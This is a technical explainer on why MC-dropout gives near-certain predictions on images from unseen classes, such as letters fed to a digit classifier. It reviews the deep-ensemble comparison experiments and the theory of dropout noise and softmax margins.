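# Overconfident MC-dropout predictions on unseen classes, and their effect when known and unknown inputs are mixed

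## Classifiers, unseen classes and MC-dropout

Monte Carlo dropout (MC-dropout) estimates how uncertain a neural network's prediction is. The user runs the same network several times on one input, each time with a different random set of its internal units switched off, and averages the outputs. When the runs disagree, the average spreads over several answers, and the user can treat the prediction as doubtful. Gal and Ghahramani proposed the method in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), and it became popular largely because it is easy to implement.

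A year later, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, tested MC-dropout on images from classes absent from the training data, such as letters given to a network that could only predict digits. For some of these images, MC-dropout put nearly all the probability on a single digit, so the prediction was certain to be wrong even though its estimated uncertainty was close to zero. This matters when a system acts on its confident predictions and sends only the uncertain ones to a person.

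### Probabilities over a fixed list of labels

A classifier for handwritten digits has ten possible answers, 0 to 9. For each image its last layer computes one number per label, the score (or logit). The softmax function then turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ labels into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. The predicted label is the one with the largest probability.

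Suppose there are only three labels, with scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 give exactly the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. So even if an image resembling none of the labels lowered all the scores equally, the probabilities would not change. Doubling the original scores to 8, 2 and 0, which doubles the differences between them, raises the top label's probability to 0.997.

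If the ten-label digit classifier is shown the letter B, its ten probabilities still sum to one and the most probable label is still a digit. Its accuracy on letters is therefore zero, however good it is at digits. Only its confidence can vary, and its least confident output is a probability of 0.1 for each digit. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) attributes a significant part of the problem to the "closed nature" of the softmax layer and proposes replacing it with a layer that has an extra output for "unknown". The ordinary softmax layer suits what *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption, that the inputs a classifier receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data.

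Ordinary training does not encourage the cautious output, because it rewards a high probability on the right label of each training image, and none of those images is a letter. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a classifier learns the features that distinguish its classes from each other. A cat-and-dog classifier may therefore confidently mislabel an airplane that has one of those features, even though the airplane looks like neither animal.

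Although training does not guarantee it, a classifier's softmax output is often less certain on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects in ten classes, and tested them on photographed digits. With a single ordinary network and no dropout averaging, the digit photograph had the less certain softmax output in about 94 percent of random pairs of one digit photograph and one CIFAR-10 test image. An average of this kind can still hide a group of unfamiliar inputs on which the network is very confident.

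### An unseen class, a distortion and an ambiguity

A digit classifier can meet trouble of several sorts, and the right response differs from one to the next.

The letter B belongs to an unseen class, one not among the training labels. The system has no correct label to choose, so it should withhold its answer.

A photograph of the digit 3 that is blurred, tilted or badly lit is a distorted input from a known class. It has a correct label, which the classifier may still predict. Ideally, the classifier's confidence falls as fast as its accuracy.

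An input from a known class can be ambiguous. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a hastily written digit that could be a 1 or a 7. People often write such digits, so the image is familiar. A perfect classifier would split its probability between 1 and 7, and more training data would not remove the split.

Researchers describe unseen classes and distortions as two types of distribution shift, and call inputs of either type out-of-distribution (OOD). In the notation of Yang and colleagues, the training data follow a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. Covariate shift changes $P(X)$ while the set of labels stays the same, and semantic shift changes $P(Y)$ as well, typically because new classes appear. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two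 as independent axes, and an input can lie far along both. If a vision system was trained on daytime images without bicycles, an image of a bicycle is an example of semantic shift, and a night image of a familiar object is an example of covariate shift.

"OOD" covers both blurred or noisy images and unseen classes, so the distinction is easy to miss in practice. Blurring usually lowers accuracy gradually, whereas accuracy on an unseen class is zero from the start. Good results on blurred or noisy images therefore don't establish how a method behaves on unseen classes.

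Mukhoti and colleagues point out that ambiguity is only meaningful for inputs that the training distribution can produce. People who write the hurried stroke mean 1 or 7 with some true frequency, which the classifier's probabilities can match. Because the letter B is neither an 8 nor a 3, there is no true frequency for an output of 60 percent "8" to match.

### From dropout to MC-dropout

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout as a training technique in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. They wanted to reduce overfitting, where a large network fits its training examples closely but does worse on new ones. They attributed part of the problem to hidden units (those between input and output) that work only in combination with particular other units. Dropout leaves out each hidden unit with probability one half every time the network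 sees a training example, so no unit can rely on any other being present. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best published result for a plain feedforward network was 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Dropout combined with a limit on the size of the weights reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

That procedure is random only during training. At test time, Hinton and colleagues used what they called the mean network, which keeps every unit and halves the outgoing weights because twice as many units are active. A single run of this network produces one set of probabilities.

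Gal and Ghahramani keep the randomness at test time. For one input $x$ the procedure goes as follows.

1. Leave dropout on and draw at random which units to switch off, with the same probability as in training.
2. Run the network and record the $K$ class probabilities. This is one dropout pass.
3. Draw a new set of units and run the network again, until there are $T$ passes.
4. Average the probabilities class by class. If $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of class $k$ in pass $t$, the averaged prediction is

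$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,k}$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest $\bar p_k$, and the uncertainty comes from the averaged probabilities and how much the passes differ. The trained weights do not change, and the passes can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth curves for a regression problem but reported that far fewer, such as ten, give a reasonable estimate.

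Their larger claim is about what the average means. In Bayesian inference one does not settle on a single set of weights $\omega$. One starts from a prior distribution over weights, uses the training data $D$ to turn it into a posterior, which favours the weights that explain the data well, and predicts with an average over that posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega$$

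Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. Gal and Ghahramani replace the posterior with the distribution $q(\omega)$ that dropout generates by setting to zero the columns of a trained weight matrix $M$ that belong to the switched-off units. They show that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, in effect minimises the mismatch (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between $q$ and the posterior of a known statistical model, the deep Gaussian process. On this interpretation, each dropout pass is a draw from an approximate posterior, and the average over passes estimates the integral. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) reject this interpretation.

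When Gal and Ghahramani proposed MC-dropout, they warned that people wrongly read a single network's softmax output as the model's confidence. They sketched a two-class example in which one fitted function, extended in a straight line to a point far from the training data, gives a probability of 1. They argued that averaging over many plausible functions would better reflect the uncertainty there.

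Their classification demonstration covers less than they promised. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, with dropout at a rate of 0.5 before the last fully connected layer, and fed it twelve progressively rotated images of a digit 1, with 100 passes for each. The predicted label was 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two and 7 for the last five. In the middle of the sequence, the softmax outputs of the passes scattered across almost the whole range from 0 to 1, which is the warning one would want. But a rotated 1 is a distorted input from a known class, so the result is little evidence of how the network would handle unseen classes such as letters.

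Their regression experiment did go beyond the training data, using measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave other values unchanged, the spread of the passes widened with distance from the data. In a network with tanh units, whose output levels off at both ends, the spread stayed bounded. Even in this favourable case, the growth of uncertainty depended on the type of unit, a design choice separate from dropout.

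The main alternative to MC-dropout considered here is the deep ensemble, which consists of several networks trained separately from different random initial weights. We average their class probabilities at test time. The formulas below also apply to deep ensembles, with separate networks in place of dropout passes.

### Measuring uncertainty from the passes

The simplest measure is the confidence, the largest class probability in the averaged prediction:

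$$\text{confidence} = \max_k \bar p_k$$

Predictive entropy takes all the classes into account:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k$$

It is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all classes have the same probability. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

Neither number shows where the uncertainty comes from, because both use only the average. For that one also needs the mean entropy of the single passes,

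$$E = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{t,k} \ln p_{t,k} \right)$$

and subtracts it from the predictive entropy to get the mutual information:

$$I = H - E$$

Mutual information measures how much the passes disagree. If they all give the same probabilities, $H$ and $E$ are equal and $I$ is zero. Smith and Gal also interpret it in Bayesian terms as the amount one would expect to learn about the network's weights from being told the true label of $x$. Researchers call this part of the uncertainty epistemic, since it comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could supply. They call the other part, $E$, aleatoric because it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data.

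Ten classes make the numbers concrete. The maximum entropy is $\ln 10$, about 2.30 nats.

| What the passes output | Confidence | Predictive entropy $H$ | Mean entropy $E$ | Mutual information $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pass gives 0.99 to the same class and spreads the rest evenly | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Nine passes in ten do that, and the tenth gives 0.99 to another class | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
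| Half the passes give 1 to one class, half give 1 to another | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Every pass gives 0.5 to each of the same two classes | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Every pass gives 0.1 to each class | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |

The two rows with an entropy of 0.69 ($\ln 2$) have the same averaged prediction for different reasons. In one, every pass splits its probability evenly, which is the right output for the stroke that could be a 1 or a 7. In the other, each pass is certain but the passes contradict each other, so all of the entropy is mutual information, and the training data probably did not determine how to classify the input.

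The top row is the problem case because an ordinary, clearly written digit would produce the same figures, so nothing in them marks the input as unfamiliar. Switching to another measure does not help. Mean entropy cannot be negative, so mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, and Smith and Gal note that low predictive entropy is enough to force mutual information down. When MC-dropout gives a letter an entropy near zero, every available measure of disagreement is therefore near zero too. A little disagreement would change that. In the second row, one pass in ten predicting another class raises the entropy about fivefold.

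Mukhoti and colleagues tested how the measures separate ambiguity from novelty. They trained five networks on a one-dimensional toy problem with one region where the training labels overlapped and a gap with no training data. Every network had high entropy in the region of overlap, but in the gap some had low entropy and others high. The ensemble's mutual information was high only in the gap, while its predictive entropy was high in both places. They saw the same inconsistency between networks with images, using MNIST with deliberately ambiguous digits added and pictures of clothing as the unseen classes. The entropy of a single softmax output separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but it took arbitrary values on clothing, and the same picture could have low entropy under one network and high entropy under another trained on the same data.

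Predictive entropy can thus be high for an ambiguous digit from a known class, which is why Li and colleagues object to treating high uncertainty as a sign that an input is OOD. It can also be low for an input from an unseen class, and this error is more dangerous because nobody checks the prediction again.

### Calibration and its limits

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the plain version: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat Y$ for the predicted label, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat P$ for the confidence,

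$$\mathbb{P}\left(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p\right) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

To estimate the departure from this ideal, one sorts $n$ test predictions by confidence into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

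A more accurate classifier is not necessarily better calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a small network from the 1990s with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The deep network was right more often, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. *VOLTA* (2026), however, cites a 2021 comparison by Minderer and colleagues in which two newer families of image classifiers, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, combined high accuracy with good calibration.

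Good calibration in this sense guarantees nothing about unseen classes. The probability in the definition is taken over a joint distribution of inputs and labels, and Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. A distribution of digits does not include letters. Suppose that two classifiers behave identically on digits, but on letters one assigns 0.1 to every digit while the other assigns 0.99 to a single digit. Both have the same ECE on a digit test set. Correcting the confidence with held-out digits does not solve this problem, because those digits contain no information about letters.

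No softmax classifier can be calibrated on inputs that all come from unseen classes. Its accuracy on them is zero, so its confidence would also have to be zero, but the largest of $K$ probabilities that sum to one is at least $1/K$. With ten digits as the known classes, the gap between confidence and accuracy is therefore at least 0.1. If MC-dropout labels a letter as a digit with a confidence of 0.99, the gap is 0.99.

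## The experiment that trained on digits and tested on letters

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues judged uncertainty estimates by their calibration and by whether a method becomes less certain when the test images come from a new class or a different dataset. Their main test of the second kind used printed letters. Another used photographs of objects, and a third, which left out MC-dropout, used a large photograph collection split into dogs and everything else.

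### The networks and the letters

The digit classifier was a small fully connected network, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. It had three hidden layers of 200 ReLU units, with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to make training more stable. With 784 input pixels and ten outputs, the network had about 239,000 weights and biases. For MC-dropout, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added dropout at a rate of 0.1 after the ReLU step in each hidden layer, so each pass switched off about 20 of the layer's 200 units.

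The members of the deep ensemble all trained on the full MNIST training set. They differed only in their random starting weights and the random order of the training images.

Some of the ensembles also used adversarial training. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, this procedure makes a second image

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss, which measures how badly the network with weights $\theta$ predicts $y$. Every pixel moves by the small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss, and the network has to learn the original label for the altered image as well. The purpose was to make predictions smoother around the training images. MC-dropout did not get this treatment.

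The letters came from NotMNIST, a dataset that Bulatov (2011) made by extracting the letters A to J from publicly available fonts. He released about 19,000 hand-cleaned images and another 500,000 uncleaned ones. When he guessed the letters by eye, he disagreed with the label in the font file for about 0.5 percent of the cleaned images and 6.5 percent of the uncleaned ones. Such errors do little harm in this experiment, because it doesn't use the letter labels and a mislabeled letter is still not a digit.

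A letter has no correct class probabilities to compare with, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues only expected the predictions to be closer to uniform on letters than on digits. *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017), a later paper that repeats the test, is stricter and treats a probability of exactly 0.1 for each digit as the ideal. Predictions on letters with entropy near zero meet neither standard.

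### Reading the entropy histograms

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues computed the predictive entropy of each test image and drew histograms, with digits in one row and letters in another. They varied $M$, the number of networks in the ensemble or the number of dropout passes.

With ten known classes the horizontal axis runs from 0 to about 2.30 nats. A peak near zero represents a group of images for which the averaged prediction puts almost everything on a single digit. One can say how much. Entropy is the average of $-\ln \bar p_k$, weighted by the probabilities themselves, and none of these terms is smaller than the one for the most probable class. It follows that

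$$\max_k \bar p_k \geq e^{-H}$$

An entropy of 0.05 therefore means a confidence of at least 0.95, and an entropy of 0.01 means at least 0.99. If the image is a letter, the predicted digit is wrong despite this confidence.

When $M = 1$, the ensemble is one ordinary network, MC-dropout is one pass with some units dropped, and the mutual information is zero for both. Adding members tends to raise the entropy of the averaged prediction, whatever the method. If the same random procedure generates every member, the expected entropy with $M+1$ members is at least as high as with $M$. This is because the average of $M+1$ outputs equals the average of the $M+1$ means found by leaving out each output in turn, and the entropy of an average is never below the average of the entropies.

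The histogram is therefore expected to move to the right as $M$ grows. The size of the shift is informative because it depends on how much the members disagree. If five networks are each completely certain about a letter and all choose the same digit, the entropy of their average prediction is zero. The entropy is 0.50 if one of them chooses another digit, and $\ln 5$, or 1.61, if each chooses a different one.

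The two methods also differ in how correlated their members are. *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* places them at opposite ends of one scale, with MC-dropout providing effectively infinite, highly correlated models and a deep ensemble providing a few independent ones. We should therefore not expect ten dropout passes and ten networks to show the same amount of disagreement, even though both give ten outputs to average.

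### Near-certain predictions for some letters

On digits, both methods had low entropy. This check was necessary because a method that was uncertain about everything would also look good on letters.

On letters, the ensemble's entropy rose much faster with $M$ than MC-dropout's did, and adversarial training moved the ensemble's peak to higher entropies faster still. MC-dropout's entropy histogram kept a peak around zero, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues concluded that MC-dropout "seems to give high confidence predictions for some of the test examples".

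The histograms support the claim that some letters get an entropy near zero. In their abstract, they write more broadly that existing methods "make overconfident predictions even on unknown classes", which a reader could take to mean that MC-dropout is overconfident about every letter.

They gave no figure for the size of this group. Estimating it from the height of the peak would be unsafe, because that height depends on the choice of bins and any smoothing. Even the total number of letters is unclear. They say they used the test split of NotMNIST, but Bulatov released a cleaned part and an uncleaned part, and advised people to test on the cleaned one. Following that advice would mean using about 19,000 letters, whereas a version on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site, has 10,000 test images.

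A mean entropy would not show whether any predictions were near-certain either. *Sampling-based Bayesian Inference with gradient uncertainty* (2018) repeated the experiment with other networks and reported a mean entropy of 0.665 nats for MC-dropout on NotMNIST. Every letter could have had an entropy of 0.665, with no near-certain predictions, or half the letters could have had an entropy of zero and the other half 1.33. Only the second pattern contains the dangerous cases, and the histogram was a good choice because it can distinguish the two.

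The position of the peak matters as much as its size because ordinary digits lie there too. Any entropy limit that accepts most digits therefore also accepts the letters in the peak. The same paper separately plots accuracy against confidence to measure how much the letters lower accuracy when they are mixed with digits.

### The letter I

Some letters look like digits, and the ensemble had trouble with them too. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ranked the letters by how much the ensemble's members disagreed, using

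$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{KL}\left(p_m \,\|\, \bar p\right)$$

where $p_m$ is the output of network $m$, $\bar p$ is the ensemble's average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are equal. The sum is exactly $M$ times the mutual information. Agreement was highest for the letter I and some forms of J, which resemble the digit 1. Disagreement was highest for letters that looked least like the training digits.

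In a plain typeface a capital I is a single vertical bar, and many people write the digit 1 the same way. If two images are identical pixel for pixel, a classifier that receives only the image has to give both the same output. The classifier was trained to predict which digit an image shows, given that it shows a digit, and for this image "almost certainly 1" is a good answer. A classifier that was less certain here would also be less certain about ordinary handwritten 1s, and its calibration on digits would suffer. Mukhoti and colleagues' point about ambiguity applies here in reverse, because the training distribution can produce this image and so there is a true frequency for the classifier to match.

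The answer "1" is still wrong for the person who printed an I. If a system receives bars meaning I and bars meaning 1 equally often, the correct probability for "1" is one half, but neither the image nor the training digits contain that information. The designer would have to supply it, for instance by using the bar's position in a postcode or by training the classifier on both labels.

Training on more labels helps less when letters have nearly the same shape. *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2025) describes a network trained with labels for all 26 handwritten letters. It most often confused I and L, labelling 187 I's as L and 221 L's as I. Many people write both letters mainly as a vertical stroke, and the small marks that distinguish them take up few pixels.

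So a confident prediction on a bar-shaped I is weak evidence against MC-dropout, but such I's probably don't account for the whole peak. If the ten letters are about equally common in the test set, only about a tenth of the images are I's, and those with serifs look less like a 1. The ensemble was tested on the same I's, so they can't easily explain why the ensemble's entropy rose so much faster than MC-dropout's.

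Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed ranked examples only for the ensemble, so their paper doesn't show which letters made up MC-dropout's peak. The most informative letters would be those on which separately trained networks disagree but the dropout passes agree. The networks' disagreement is evidence that the training digits allow more than one answer for these letters, so resemblance to a digit does much less to justify MC-dropout's confidence.

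### House numbers, objects and dogs

The second test largely avoids the problem of lookalikes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and tested on CIFAR-10. Both sets consist of 32-by-32-pixel colour images, but the frogs and trucks in CIFAR-10 don't resemble digits the way an I resembles a 1. For SVHN, they replaced the fully connected network with a convolutional one, which applies the same small filters all over an image.

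As with the letters, MC-dropout made overconfident predictions on the objects, and the ensemble was more uncertain about them. This makes it unlikely that the result on letters was specific to one typeface or one small network. The paper again showed histograms without giving the share of images with near-zero entropy.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for their third test. They trained only on the dog classes and then tested on dogs and non-dogs. They took this split from *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016), which addresses a different problem, recognising a new class from very few examples. That paper trained its network on everything except the 118 dog classes and used the dogs as the unseen classes, so the later test reversed the two groups' roles.

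As the ensemble grew, its predictions on non-dogs became more uncertain, by both entropy and confidence. This is evidence that averaging more networks helps with large photographs. But the test varied only the size of the ensemble and did not include MC-dropout, so it does not show how MC-dropout would have behaved on the same images. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues said that limited computing power had restricted their ordinary ImageNet experiment to ensembles. The entropies from the dog test also can't be compared directly with those for letters, because the maximum entropy with 118 known classes is $\ln 118$, or 4.77 nats, about twice the maximum for ten digits.

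### How fair was the comparison?

The histograms for letters show MC-dropout at a single rate, 0.1. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mention in a footnote to an earlier experiment on digits that they also tried 0.5 and that it performed worse. In that experiment they measured accuracy and two scores for the quality of the predicted probabilities. A network can do worse on digits and still be more appropriately uncertain about letters. At a rate of 0.5, each pass switches off about 100 units in a layer instead of 20, so the passes can differ more.

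This choice may have mattered. *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* reports that the ensemble's advantage over dropout on NotMNIST did not appear with LeNet, a small convolutional network, and a dropout rate of 0.5. Both the architecture and the rate differed from the original experiment, so we can't tell which was responsible. Still, the result shows that the size of the original gap isn't a fixed property of the two methods.

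Lakshminarayanan and colleagues observe that a sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, which a dropout rate fixed in advance does not do. A defender of the Bayesian interpretation could therefore object that their test, though fair to MC-dropout with a hand-chosen rate, is less informative about versions that adjust the rate to the data.

Comparing the methods at equal $M$ also favours the ensemble in one respect. With $M = 10$, both methods run a network ten times for each test image, but the ensemble also needs ten training runs and ten stored sets of weights, while MC-dropout needs one of each. For the digit classifier, this means storing about 2.4 million numbers instead of 239,000, which hardly matters on a modern computer, but a tenfold increase is a substantial burden for a large network.

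One of the paper's reviewers made this criticism in the public NeurIPS 2017 reviews, calling the direct comparisons unfair because running another dropout pass should be much faster than training another network. The reviewer added that, judging by the figures, the ensemble still did better with fewer members. That answers part of the objection, but we still don't know what MC-dropout would achieve if its user put the saved training time into a larger network.

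Using the saving to run extra passes is unlikely to remove the peak. More passes bring the average closer to a limit, the mean over all possible sets of switched-off units, and a letter stays in the peak if its entropy at that limit is near zero. Suppose that one set in a hundred makes the network certain of a 7 and the rest make it certain of a 3. As passes are added, the entropy settles at about 0.056. A small number of passes might miss the 7 altogether, and extra passes would correct that error, but the prediction would still be 99 percent "3".

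Adversarial training complicates the comparison in another way. If an ensemble trained with it beats MC-dropout trained without it, the gap could come from the separate networks or from the altered training images. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested ensembles without adversarial training, which allow a cleaner comparison. Another NeurIPS reviewer considered adversarial training the weakest part of the paper and asked whether simpler changes to the training images, such as random crops, would work as well, but the case against MC-dropout does not depend on the answer.

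The choice of letters limits the result more than any of these points about method. *THE MNIST DATABASE* explains that each handwritten digit was scaled to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred in a 28 by 28 image by its centre of mass. NotMNIST letters come from fonts, so they differ from the digits in style as well as class. A network's uncertainty about them could therefore be a response to the unfamiliar style, the unfamiliar class or both. Handwritten letters would separate the two better, and the American collection of handwriting samples from which MNIST came includes them.

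This weakness makes MC-dropout's failure more serious, since the method was almost certain about some images that differed from its training data in two ways at once. It also makes the ensemble's success less reassuring, because the unseen classes that cause the most trouble in practice may be much closer to the known ones.

The same reservation applies to the dogs. Most non-dog images in ImageNet look nothing like a dog, but an unfamiliar breed looks much like the familiar ones. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* illustrates the difference with a test in which a program had to match a photograph to one of five unseen classes, given a single example of each. Using features from an ImageNet classifier, the program was right 87.6 percent of the time when the unseen classes were chosen at random and 59.8 percent when they were all dogs. Training the ensemble on some breeds and testing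 it on the others would be a harder version of the dog test.

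## Why dropout passes agree on inputs from unseen classes

A letter from the peak near zero in MC-dropout's histogram might have a predictive entropy of 0.05 nats, and therefore a confidence of at least 0.951. This means the passes give the winning digit an average probability of at least 0.951, which is at most 0.049 short of certainty. At most about a tenth of the passes can give that digit a probability below one half, because each of those passes is more than 0.5 short.

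The actual limit is tighter. For a given confidence above one half, entropy is lowest when one other class has all the remaining probability, and even then a confidence of 0.951 gives an entropy of 0.20. An entropy of 0.05 requires a confidence of about 0.991, so fewer than two passes in a hundred can predict a different class.

Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so it does not expose the error either. The remaining question is why nearly all the networks, each with different units dropped, choose the same digit for an image that isn't a digit.

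The passes all use the same trained weights, and at a dropout rate of 0.1 about 90 percent of the units active in one pass are also active in the next. Training also pushes the passes towards the same answers on digits, because it favours the right digit whichever units are dropped, and no part of it encourages different answers on other inputs.

### How much noise dropout adds

A very small model shows how far the passes can differ. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, analysed a single linear layer, extending and correcting a calculation that Osband had published in a 2016 workshop paper. The layer's output is a sum over $K$ units:

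$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of unit $k$, and $d_k$ is 1 with probability $p$ (the unit stays on) and 0 otherwise. The dropout rate is $1-p$. Verdoja and Kyrki assume that training brings all the weights to the same value $w$, so the output is $w$ times the number of active units. That number has mean $Kp$ and variance $Kp(1-p)$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = wKp, \qquad \text{Var}[f] = w^2 K p (1-p)$$

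Training looks for the $w$ that minimises the expected squared distance from the target $y$, the mean of the observed values. This distance is the variance plus the squared error of the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-y)^2] = w^2Kp(1-p) + (wKp - y)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w = y/(1-p+Kp)$, and therefore

$$\text{Var}[f] = \frac{Kp(1-p)\,y^2}{(1-p+Kp)^2}$$

Each hidden layer in the digit classifier has 200 units. At a dropout rate of 0.1, a pass keeps an average of 180 units per layer, with a standard deviation of 4.2. The output varies in the same proportion, by about 2.4 percent. At a rate of 0.5, a pass keeps an average of 100 units, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so the output varies by about 7 percent. The table applies the formula to other widths.

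| Units in the layer | Standard deviation at dropout rate 0.1, as a share of the mean output | The same at dropout rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.7% | 14.1% |
| 200 | 2.4% | 7.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.7% | 2.2% |

Wider layers have less relative noise because the effects of dropping many units independently partly cancel. To keep the noise at 2.4 percent after widening the layer from 200 to 2,000 units, the user would have to raise the dropout rate from 0.1 to about 0.53.

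The formula does not include the number of training examples or their scatter. Verdoja and Kyrki tested this with 500 units and two sets of 3,200 values centred on 10, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. For a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula gives a variance of 0.050 in both cases. They measured 0.058 for the first set and 0.076 for the second, and attributed the differences to sampling noise. Small differences between the trained weights would also raise the variance, since equal weights give the smallest variance for a given mean output. The variance across passes was still less than a third higher for the second set, even though the variance of the data was a hundred times larger.

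The standard error of a mean estimated from 3,200 values is about 0.018 for the first set and 0.18 for the second, and with 32 values both would be ten times larger. By contrast, the predicted spread of the dropout passes is about 0.22 in all four cases.

### Why small noise rarely changes the winner

In a classifier, agreement between passes depends on the margin, the difference between the two highest scores. Suppose the margin behaves like Verdoja and Kyrki's output, with 200 units that contribute equally, and has a mean of 5. With two classes, softmax turns a margin of 5 into a probability of 0.9933. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the margin's standard deviation is 0.12, and moving one standard deviation either way changes the probability to 0.9925 or 0.9941. At a rate of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.35 and the probabilities are 0.9905 and 0.9953. For a pass to predict the other class,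 its margin would have to fall more than 42 standard deviations below the mean at the lower rate, or 14 at the higher one.

Real margins are rarely this one-sided, because some units favour one class and some the other. Suppose 110 units each favour a 3 over a 7 by a fixed amount, and 90 favour the 7 by the same amount. Most of their contributions to the margin cancel, but the noise from switching units off still adds up. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the standard deviation of the margin rises to 24 percent of its mean, so a tie is still more than four standard deviations below the mean. At 0.5 it is 71 percent, and about 7 percent of passes predict a 7.

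This suggests that the letters in the peak near zero are those for which the active units mostly point to the same digit. It also suggests that the dropout rate matters most for letters for which the active units point to different digits. That would fit the repeat of the letter test in which the ensemble's advantage disappeared at a dropout rate of 0.5, although the architecture had also changed.

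The illustration is much simpler than a real network. The digit classifier had dropout in three hidden layers, so noise from the first layer passes through the others and can turn their ReLU units on or off. If each layer multiplied the margin by an independent factor with 2.4 percent noise, the total noise would be about 4 percent, but real layers may not combine this way. Batch normalisation shifts values as well as rescaling them, so the noise in a score can stop being proportional to the score.

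Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums, also affect the spread of the passes, because dropout leaves them unchanged. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a small non-linear network on noisy data whose mean was 0.5 everywhere. With a bias in the last layer, the network set all its weights to zero and used the bias to output the mean, so the spread vanished. Without that bias, the spread was constant and proportional to the dropout rate. In further tests on noise-free functions, also without the bias, the spread grew with the size of the output, as in the linear model.

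Finally, the single-layer model shows that noise of a few percent is unlikely to overturn a large margin, but because the model has no input, it cannot explain why a letter would have a large margin.

### Inputs far from the training data

One possible explanation is the shape of the functions that ReLU networks compute. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) prove a theorem about how a classifier's uncertainty changes as an input moves ever further from the training data.

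They assume a network built from ReLU units, with softmax at the end. As long as the pattern of units that output zero stays the same, the whole network before softmax reduces to one linear formula,

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

in which the entry $v_{cd}$ of the matrix $V$ is the rate at which the score of class $c$ changes with input feature $d$. The patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of convex regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$.

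Multiplying one feature by a growing factor $\alpha$ and leaving the others alone moves the input away along a straight line. The input cannot leave a convex region and come back, because the stretch in between would have to belong to that region too. Since there are finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves, and from there every score is a straight-line function of $\alpha$.

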